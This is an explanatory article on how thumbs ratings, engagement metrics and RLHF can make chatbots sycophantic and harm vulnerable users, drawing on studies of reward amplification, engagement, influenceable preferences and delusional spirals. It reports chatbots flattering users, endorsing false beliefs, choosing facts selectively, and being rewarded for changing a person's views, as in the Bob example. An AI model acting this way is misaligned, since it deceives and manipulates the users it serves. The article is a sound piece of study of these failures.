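# How User Ratings and Engagement Signals Shape Chatbot Behaviour, Sycophancy and Harm to Vulnerable Users

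## What user feedback is and how it reaches a chatbot's behaviour

In chatbot development, user feedback is any signal that comes from the people who use the product. Users give some of it deliberately, for example by clicking a thumbs-up under a reply, and companies infer some from behaviour, such as whether a person returns the next day. Companies use these signals to adjust the large language model that writes the replies and to choose which version to release to the public.

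A chatbot sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which he prefers. For example, a man might write late at night that his sister has stopped answering his calls and that he wants to cut her off for good. One reply tells him he is right to protect himself from someone who does not value him. The other says the silence must hurt and asks whether something might have happened to her. He picks the first because it feels better that night, and his choice is recorded with the conversation and both replies. Nobody knows yet whether he will be glad of the advice in a month. Whether millions of such records make a chatbot more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, and whether that harms anyone, depends first on what the records contain.

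### The signals

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval or disapproval of one reply | The reason, and the view of everyone who did not click |
| Emoji reaction | A warm response to one message | Whether the message was accurate |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies the user prefers | Whether either reply was any good |
| Regenerated answer | A request for another attempt | Whether the reply was wrong, dull or merely unwelcome |
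| Written follow-up | Praise, correction or a rephrased request | People who got what they needed and left |
| Message count | How long the user kept going | Whether the user was absorbed, stuck or unable to stop |
| Return visit | That the user came back | Which reply brought them back, and whether they are better off |

Users rarely give deliberate ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts are concentrated in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. People often use one to close a conversation warmly, so a heart partly reflects that the chat ended pleasantly. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if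 the user has opted out of training.

Behavioural signals are plentiful, but using them requires assumptions about what they mean. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version that number was one, so an angry objection counted as much as a delighted response. They also treated every regenerated reply as unsatisfactory and every other reply as acceptable, including bad replies that users put up with.

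Users' follow-up messages are a richer but messier form of feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained some feedback, mostly complaints, corrections and rephrasings, and rarely praise. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests.

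### Three routes from signal to behaviour

Pre-training teaches a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and then run reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring replies less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can have a large effect on the model or almost none, depending on their weight relative to the other signals.

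People cannot score every reply that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments, and let it do the scoring. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its usual form the data are comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each reply a number r. The standard assumption, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out, is

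P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. If people in the data choose the validating reply 73% of the time, the reward model fits that choice best by scoring validation about one point higher. It has no access to the reason. The chatbot then trains to maximise

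average r − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far its replies have drifted (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty limits how far the chatbot can chase the score, without correcting anything the score has wrong.

Developers can also train a reward model on reactions that users give only rarely. Han and colleagues took a million replies from Meta's chatbot, labelled each by whether it had received a heart, and over-sampled the hearted ones until they made up 10% of the data. Their reward model estimated the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. When training the chatbot, they gave that estimate a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Chai's developers used a reward model without changing the chatbot's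 parameters. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

A company can also skip the reward model and train on the thumbs labels directly. Users generally rate single replies, and comparison-based methods need two replies to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, needs only a mark of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each reply. It borrows from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky the idea that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. For each rated reply the method computes

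r = log(probability of the reply under the new model / probability under the starting model).

If training has doubled the chance of a reply, r is log 2, about 0.69. The reference point z is the average shift across the new model's replies in general. Training then tries to raise these values:

- for a thumbs-up, λ_D × σ(β(r − z));
- for a thumbs-down, λ_U × σ(β(z − r)).

Training therefore rewards the model for making approved replies more likely than its general drift would, and disapproved replies less likely. Here β sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two λ weights let developers compensate when one label is scarce, which matters when most users never click. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, and their model still outperformed one trained on the full data with a leading pair-based method.

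The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the current model has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as some protection against mislabelled data. It probably does help with stray clicks, but it doesn't correct for a leaning that most users share. They also prove that when people disagree about two replies and the λ weights are equal, the KTO update favours the reply that the majority prefers, so if most users prefer validation, the update favours validating replies.

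Feedback can shape behaviour without entering training. Before a release, a company may run an A/B test, giving a new version to randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Suppose five candidates differ slightly, and unintentionally, in how readily they agree. If users click thumbs-up more often for agreement, and the candidates are otherwise alike, the most agreeable one tends to win. Selection cannot create a behaviour that no candidate has, so it shapes behaviour less precisely than training does, but its effects can accumulate if each winner becomes the starting point for the next update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew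 within days as sycophantic, had won its A/B test on user preference and daily return.

Small differences can decide such a test. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts. One of Meta's candidates raised the rate by 9.7%, or roughly 97 extra hearts per million prompts, just enough for statistical significance (p = 0.034). A reward model can also predict the result without a live test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later gave. Han and colleagues suggest using the prediction to block releases that would lower the rate, but only alongside other checks, because the prediction alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

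### Users and paid raters

When OpenAI first applied RLHF to a general assistant, it relied on hired raters. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) recounts that for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, the company engaged about 40 people through contractors, onboarded them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. Such a rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's question, whereas the man with the silent sister is judging an answer about his own life.

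That stake is a reason to listen to users. They know whether the code ran or the recipe worked, and Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators often do not share users' priorities. But it also gives users reasons to like a reply regardless of its quality, such as being spared an awkward phone call or absolved of blame.

User feedback also differs from paid annotation in how much information the model has about the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will score its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. A user's messages, and any stored memory of earlier chats, reveal information about the person who will rate the reply. Training can then reward one manner with a confident user and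 another with a dependent one. Some paid annotators, however, also converse with the model and reveal information about themselves.

### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English a sycophant flatters powerful people insincerely to get something from them, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions to that effect. Research on chatbots drops the motive and keeps the pattern: sycophancy is fitting a response to what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The forms that researchers have measured, several of which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) surveys, include these:

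- Agreeing with a stated view. A user remarks that Sydney is surely Australia's capital, and the reply confirms it.
- Giving way to doubt. The chatbot answers correctly, the user asks "are you sure?", and the chatbot apologises and changes the answer.
- Repeating a mistake. A user credits a poem to the wrong poet, and the analysis keeps the wrong name.
- Inflated praise. The same essay gets a better review once the user mentions having written it.
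- Conformity over many turns. The chatbot rejects a false claim twice and accepts it on the fifth push.
- Social sycophancy, the excessive validation of a user's feelings, actions or self-image. A user admits to reading a partner's private messages, and the reply calls it healthy self-protection.

Warmth alone does not make a reply sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (accommodating the user) and epistemic integrity (roughly, honesty about what is true and well supported). A chatbot can tell the man that his sister's silence must hurt without compromising the truth, but if it tells him that she does not value him, it asserts something that nobody in the conversation knows. Social cases like this are harder to score than factual questions such as the capital of Australia, and studies define sycophancy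 differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* began with nine candidate facets, including agreement, uncritical evaluation, over-affiliation and excitement, so two studies that both report "sycophancy" may have measured rather different things.

### What a rating in the moment leaves out

Users usually give a thumbs-up within seconds or minutes of a reply, but the effects of its advice, such as a quarrel or reconciliation with a sister, may not appear for weeks. The rating can reflect those effects only through the user's guess about them, and a reward model trained on ratings learns to predict ratings. Two replies that feel equally good at the time get the same label even if one later leads to an estrangement, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not distinguish them. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons ratings can mislead training, and OpenAI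 acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the withdrawn update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Return visits are recorded after the conversation, but they don't show whether it helped, because people come back both to things that help them and to things they cannot leave alone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in days 8 to 14. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, but also that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. To learn how a user is doing, someone would have to ask them later or use another outcome measure, such as a symptom questionnaire.

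The case against training on user feedback rests on three claims: people reward agreement, training or selection amplifies that preference, and the resulting behaviour harms some users. Any of these could be false while the others are true. People might prefer agreement so slightly that giving accuracy more weight cancels the effect. A chatbot might learn to flatter its users but do no more than irritate nearly all of them. An agreeable chatbot might also do damage even though its agreeableness came mainly from its pre-training text, in which case better feedback would reduce the harm less than its advocates hope. Williams and colleagues (2024) thought it still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from each source.

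## Theory: when rewarding approval produces more agreement, and when approval and benefit part

Amplification is the easiest of the three claims to treat mathematically, because the standard training objective has an exact solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses that solution to derive a condition under which training on human preferences makes a model endorse more of its users' mistakes. When the condition does not hold, the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

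### How training turns a reward into behaviour

They start from a base model, meaning the model before preference training, which gives reply y to prompt x with probability π_base(y | x). Training searches for new probabilities π that maximise

average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

This is the usual RLHF objective, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, except that Shapira and colleagues weight the KL penalty by 1/β instead of β. A large β in their formulas therefore means strong pressure towards high reward.

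A model free to take on any probabilities whatever would reach the maximum at

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight, exp(βr), that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 1, a reply that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7, and at β = 5 by a factor of 148. A reply that the base model would never write stays at zero.

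Now let g be any feature of a reply, for example 1 if the reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The covariance theorem gives the effect of training on that feature:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance runs over the base model's own replies. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when the agreeing replies tend to carry the large weights. The theorem covers length or emojis just as well, and it would cover excessive comforting too, although Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the prompt states or implies.

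For a yes-or-no feature, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the base model's rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model almost never endorses the belief, because there is little agreement to amplify. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the sign of the expression depends only on the mean gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, a little training produces more agreement.

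Average scores become less reliable for predicting whether training will increase agreement as optimisation pressure (β) grows. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually tactful, scores 2. Agreement then averages 1 and correction 0.2. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, training at β = 1 raises that to 42%, but training at β = 3 lowers it to 17%, because stronger training favours the few highest-scoring replies, which are corrections. The numbers are illustrative, and the construction follows a counterexample in the paper. Similarly, a few flattering replies with very high scores can lead training to increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

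### A worked example with two rewards

Companies usually combine several rewards. The following example is illustrative throughout. A base model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time. The primary reward scores agreeing replies 0.4 below correcting ones, and a reward built from thumbs ratings scores them 1.0 above. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the combined gap is

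1.0w − 0.4(1 − w) = 1.4w − 0.4,

which changes sign at w ≈ 0.29. If all agreeing replies score alike and all corrections score alike, the rate of agreement after training is

0.3 × exp(β × gap) / (0.3 × exp(β × gap) + 0.7).

| Weight on thumbs | Gap | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 28% | 19% | 4% |
| 0.3 | +0.02 | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.4 | +0.16 | 33% | 49% | 91% |

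The weight w determines whether training raises or lowers agreement, and the pressure β determines how far it moves. Training makes the model worse than its base once w passes 0.29, but the thumbs reward does some damage well below that threshold. At β = 5, training with no thumbs reward lowers agreement from 30% to 5%, while training with w = 0.2 lowers it only to 19%. A developer who saw only the drop to 19% might conclude that the thumbs reward was harmless.

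The threshold also depends on how strongly the primary reward favours correction. If that preference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold falls to w ≈ 0.09, and the apparently safe weight of 0.2 now gives 44% agreement at β = 5. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update describes this kind of weakening. By contrast, a base model that endorsed the belief only 2% of the time would reach just 4% agreement at w = 0.4 and β = 5. The effect of a real weight also depends on the scale of each reward, so a weight of 0.3 at one company may have a quite different effect at another.

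### Where a gap in favour of agreement comes from

A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices. Sycophancy depends on how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply, the log-odds for that pair are log(P / (1 − P)), and Shapira and colleagues average these over all mixed pairs. With unlimited data and a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

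That differs from a simple majority vote, because one lopsided defeat can outweigh several narrow wins. Suppose four out of five agreeing replies each beat a correction 65% of the time, while the fifth is so crass that it wins only 5% of the time. Agreement wins 53% of the comparisons, yet its average score is about 0.09 lower than the correction's. Even when the reward model cannot represent the preferences exactly, agreement is guaranteed a higher average score if the lean towards it exceeds a margin that grows with the model's error.

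Raters who like agreement will favour whichever view the user holds. This bias need not favour either side of a debate, so balancing a dataset across opinions doesn't remove it.

Raters might favour agreement because the agreeing reply seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, and that such "author-coupled" training yields more sycophantic models than training on independent raters. Thumbs ratings are inherently author-coupled, so the conjecture applies directly to them. Only audits of real raters' ratings can show how strongly they favour agreement, which the theory needs as an input.

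### Choosing among drafts, and a test on real reward models

Chai's method of sending the highest-scoring of several drafts is known as best-of-N selection, where N is the number of drafts. It changes a feature g by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Only the ranking matters here, so a tiny lead is enough if it is consistent. Suppose drafts agree with the false belief 30% of the time and every agreeing draft outscores every correction. With four drafts, the chance of sending an agreeing one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If every correction outscores every agreeing draft, the chance is 0.3⁴, which is below 1%.

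Shapira and colleagues then measured reward gaps on factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or responds to the chatbot's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so correction scored higher on most of them.

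They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different chatbot. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF training than before.

The agreement between theory and test is encouraging, but the 30–40% figure is rough. The two instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models may therefore have given higher scores partly for an encouraging style. Some test questions are also odd. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that is hardly a mistake. The three reward models were small (0.4 to 7 billion parameters), and comparison data may differ from thumbs ratings in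 a live product.

The proofs about training also assume that the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and that the chatbot reaches the exact optimum. In practice, data is limited and training only approximates the optimum. Shapira and colleagues accept that the resulting errors, or a model's exploitation of flaws in its reward, could alter the predicted effect. The best-of-N formula is more robust because it describes the selection exactly.

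### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics yields a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for the model that stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce, while endorsing a false belief no more often than the base model did. Exactly one model fits. A developer could reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief, with

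λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)).

If training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero and training is unchanged. In the example with w = 0.4 and β = 5, λ equals the gap of 0.16, and agreement goes back from 49% to 30%. The penalty doesn't reduce agreement below the base model's rate, so a base model that already flatters people keeps doing so as often as before. A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising.

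Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. The penalty is hard to apply in practice because a developer needs software that can detect, during training, both that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it. A reply can endorse a belief through selective framing without quite stating it, and training will push the model towards whatever endorsements the detector misses.

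Applying the penalty looks manageable for a question about the capital of Australia. In the case of the silent sister, the developer can't tell whether the man's belief is false, and so doesn't know whether to apply it. Penalising every supportive reply would punish warmth. A version for emotional conversations would need a way to recognise excessive validation, which the theory doesn't provide.

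### When longer use means less benefit

All of this takes approval as given and leaves open whether people are better off when they get more of what they approve of. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines that question for engagement, using a model of feeds of posts and videos. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but, like a host who refills the crisps because the guests have emptied the bowl, it can observe only what they do.

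Each user in the model has two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the current item and, with probability p, moves straight on to the next. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. While still interested, the reflective self gets an average value v from each item. After each item its interest survives with probability q, and the time spent on an item would have been worth W elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span. For a user who visits at all, the expected benefit to the reflective self and the expected number of items are

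benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p),

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p).

In both formulas, the term with q covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wanted. The term with p covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing more and loses W at every step.

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and no moreishness, an average visit lasts 2 items and has a benefit of 4. If a redesign lengthens the average visit to 3 items, the platform records the same increase whatever the cause. But the benefit rises to 6 if the redesign holds the user's real interest for longer (q = 2/3), and falls to 3 if it makes the content moreish (p = 0.5).

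Engagement keeps rising with moreishness until p = 0.8, where the average visit lasts 6 items and gives the user no net benefit. Beyond that point the user's reflective self expects a loss and the user stops visiting, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

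Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when nobody acts on impulse. Some content has a longer span but less value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short clip would have done. A chatbot that spreads a simple answer over ten messages would fit the same description. But according to the paper, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

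A platform can try to find out which situation it is in by surveying a small sample of users to check whether changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction, or by asking people how long they had meant to stay. It can also track how many people visit, since longer visits by fewer people suggest moreishness. In this model, return visits are more informative than session length because the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

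That last inference assumes that users foresee what a visit will be worth to them, which may not be true of some chatbot users. A lonely person who opens a companion app at two in the morning may not be making a reflective decision. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the users in their model do not change over time, whereas other research suggests that habits play a large part in overuse. They also note that their model omits the effects of past consumption, which models of addiction include.

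They also assume that each item is independent of the last, which is untrue of a conversation. The direction of the error is hard to guess. Having to type a message may give the reflective self more chances to stop than an autoplaying feed does. In an extension of the model, a forced choice of this kind interrupts the impulse, but attractive previews of what comes next can revive it. A chatbot's closing question or offer might have a similar effect to those previews.

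### When the chatbot changes the person who rates it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the reflective self wants the same things at the end of a visit as at the beginning. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a mathematical model called a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and allows the system's actions to change it. The same action can then earn a different reward R_θ depending on whether the person judges it before or after the change.

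In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob dislikes such content and scores his first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so over any horizon longer than two steps, the system scores highest by converting Bob and keeping him converted. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and consider it close to what recommender systems that learn from clicks optimise.

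Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to a final-reward objective, which judges everything by the preferences the person has at the end. Bob's initial dislike is then ignored, and the system is rewarded for changing his mind, even over a single step. A thumbs-up works in much the same way. The man with the silent sister rates the reply after it has told him that his sister does not value him, and if the reply has persuaded him, he rates it as someone who already believes it. On this view, training may reward whatever wins the rater over, and the paper mentions flattery, an authoritative manner and withheld information.

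Judging by the user's original preferences causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a developer fits a reward model to the initial preferences of Charlie, a therapy client, and then trains a chatbot to maximise that reward over long conversations. If Charlie initially endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, this training gives the chatbot an incentive to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

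A common response to the faults of thumbs ratings is to ask for feedback over a longer period. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether that would help. Some recommended short horizons as a safeguard against manipulation, while others gave cases in which a short horizon caused it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating kinds of influence. Clickbait brings immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. Converting Bob reduces reward at first and increases it later, so a longer horizon makes it worthwhile. Asking users after a month whether a conversation helped would catch advice they had come to regret, but it would also reward a chatbot for changing users so that they don't regret it.

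The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either leaves some incentive for unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One requires that every version of the person do at least as well, by its own standards, as if the system had done nothing. This permits influence that all versions welcome, which matters for therapy chatbots because their purpose is beneficial influence. In Bob's case, however, only inaction meets this requirement. Another objective uses the standards of one chosen version of the person, as Kleinberg and colleagues in effect do when they side with the reflective self.

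That choice needs an ethical defence, because it can't be justified by the mathematics alone. The same numbers would apply to good teaching if Bob's two states were "dislikes algebra" and "enjoys algebra".

The paper shows an incentive for manipulation, but a model may never act on it. Training may not find the manipulative strategy, or the model may lack the ability to carry it out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues later looked for such strategies in training experiments with simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that Bob's conversion also depends on the scores they gave him.

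The paper's definition of influence compares what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and that comparison is hard to make for a chatbot someone has used daily for a year. The paper's objectives also match real training methods only loosely, since it lists standard RLHF for language models under both final reward and a short-sighted objective that ignores the future.

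### How agreement can mislead a careful user

Bob changes because the example stipulates it. For a mechanism by which conversation could change a mind, one can turn to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

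1. She voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts, such as news headlines. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot passes on one claim. With probability π it acts sycophantically and chooses the claim, true or invented, that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
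4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

On that assumption, each claim shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5. A single claim that vaccines are dangerous raises her confidence in that false view from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to voice doubts in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will respond with more claims of danger. Once she has heard twelve more claims of danger than of safety, her confidence passes 99%, the threshold Chandra and colleagues use for a catastrophic delusional spiral.

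They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any users spiralled. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the user receives no real information and is equally likely to become certain of either view. They also simulated a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the agreeing chatbot at every value of π above zero, so agreement adds to the harm caused by false claims alone.

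In the simulations, a chatbot that never stated anything false lowered the rate of spirals, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1. A truthful chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. When two facts are available, at least one supports the false view 64% of the time, so a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot can offer support that often to a user who has just voiced that view, compared with 40% for an impartial one. The user mistakes the selected facts for a random sample.

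Chandra and colleagues also tested a forewarned user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She estimates that frequency, π, while also estimating whether vaccines are safe. Forewarning made spirals much rarer, but they stayed significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined from π = 0.6, because she quickly notices very frequent flattery. When the chatbot was both sycophantic and truthful, the excess persisted from π = 0.2 upwards. Truthful sycophancy misled the forewarned user more than sycophancy that invented facts, and the researchers suspect this is because selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones.

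The effects on forewarned users must be small, however. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in a falsehood, a user needs evidence that favours it by 99 to 1. If she is right about how the chatbot works, such evidence arises in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible (by Ville's inequality). The high rates, up to one half, occur only for the user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. That user updates perfectly on a false assumption, which is a weaker sense of "ideal" than the paper's title suggests. In this model, telling people that chatbots flatter would therefore help a good deal, if they could act on the warning as consistently as the forewarned user does.

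Chandra and colleagues argue that even slight increases are dangerous in a product with a very large number of users. The warning is reasonable, but multiplying their rates by the number of users would not show how many people would be harmed. They chose the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversations arbitrarily, aiming only for plausible values, and they claim that the patterns are robust but do not claim this for the rates. As a rough guide to π, the chance that a chatbot picks the most confirming claim available in a given turn, they cite a benchmark on which leading models were sycophantic 50–70% of the time. A score on test questions does not measure that chance in a long personal conversation.

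The simulated user also has no other source of information. A real user may talk to a pharmacist or a friend, and that independent evidence would weaken the loop. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems right for errors that make people credulous, but people also forget, lose interest and refuse to change their minds, and a stubborn user may be safer than one who fully takes every claim into account. But someone in a manic episode may begin far closer to certainty than 50%. The model covers only belief, so it leaves out the long hours of use and the withdrawal from other people that often accompany real cases.

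### From directions to sizes

None of these models gives the size of an effect in a real product. Estimating the effect of training would require knowing how differently a company's own reward from thumbs ratings scores agreeing and correcting replies, how much weight that reward carries, and how strongly the training run optimises for it. Only the company has much of this information. Estimating the effect on users would require knowing how often long personal conversations contain selective agreement, what else the users consult, and how they are doing some weeks later. Outsiders can most easily begin by measuring how far raters favour agreement, using choices between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user's mistake.

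## Audits of ratings: what people reward when they judge a response

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration that models trained with RLHF repeat their users' views. In each test question, a user describes their background and beliefs, raises an issue in politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the model to choose between two positions. The models tended to choose the position that fit the user's description, and larger models generally did so more. Perez and colleagues suspected that flawed human preferences caused this, but checking that required evidence of what raters had rewarded, and their test measured only the models' answers.

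### What wins in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did so after finding sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers fitted

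P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula, and each α measures how much a feature helps a reply to win when the other features are equal. Their Bayesian method started from the assumption that every α was close to zero, which guards against reading too much into chance patterns.

The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors that a response would be preferred, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. An agreeing reply would therefore be preferred in at most about 56% of otherwise equal pairs, which corresponds to a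 reward lead of 0.24 points. The amplification theorem implies that strong optimisation can magnify even a lead of that size. At β = 5, a 0.24-point lead would multiply the odds of the agreeing reply by 3.3.

Sharma and colleagues also compared sycophantic replies with corrections more directly, using 266 misconceptions. A model wrote replies that argued for each misconception, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored them lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure probably exaggerates how much the reward model favours agreement, because the comparison was between a polished argument and a reply that gave no reasons.

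Five crowdworkers judged each pair, choosing between the sycophantic reply and the correction with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They had no internet access and, unlike users who rate their own chats, were judging replies to someone else's mistakes.

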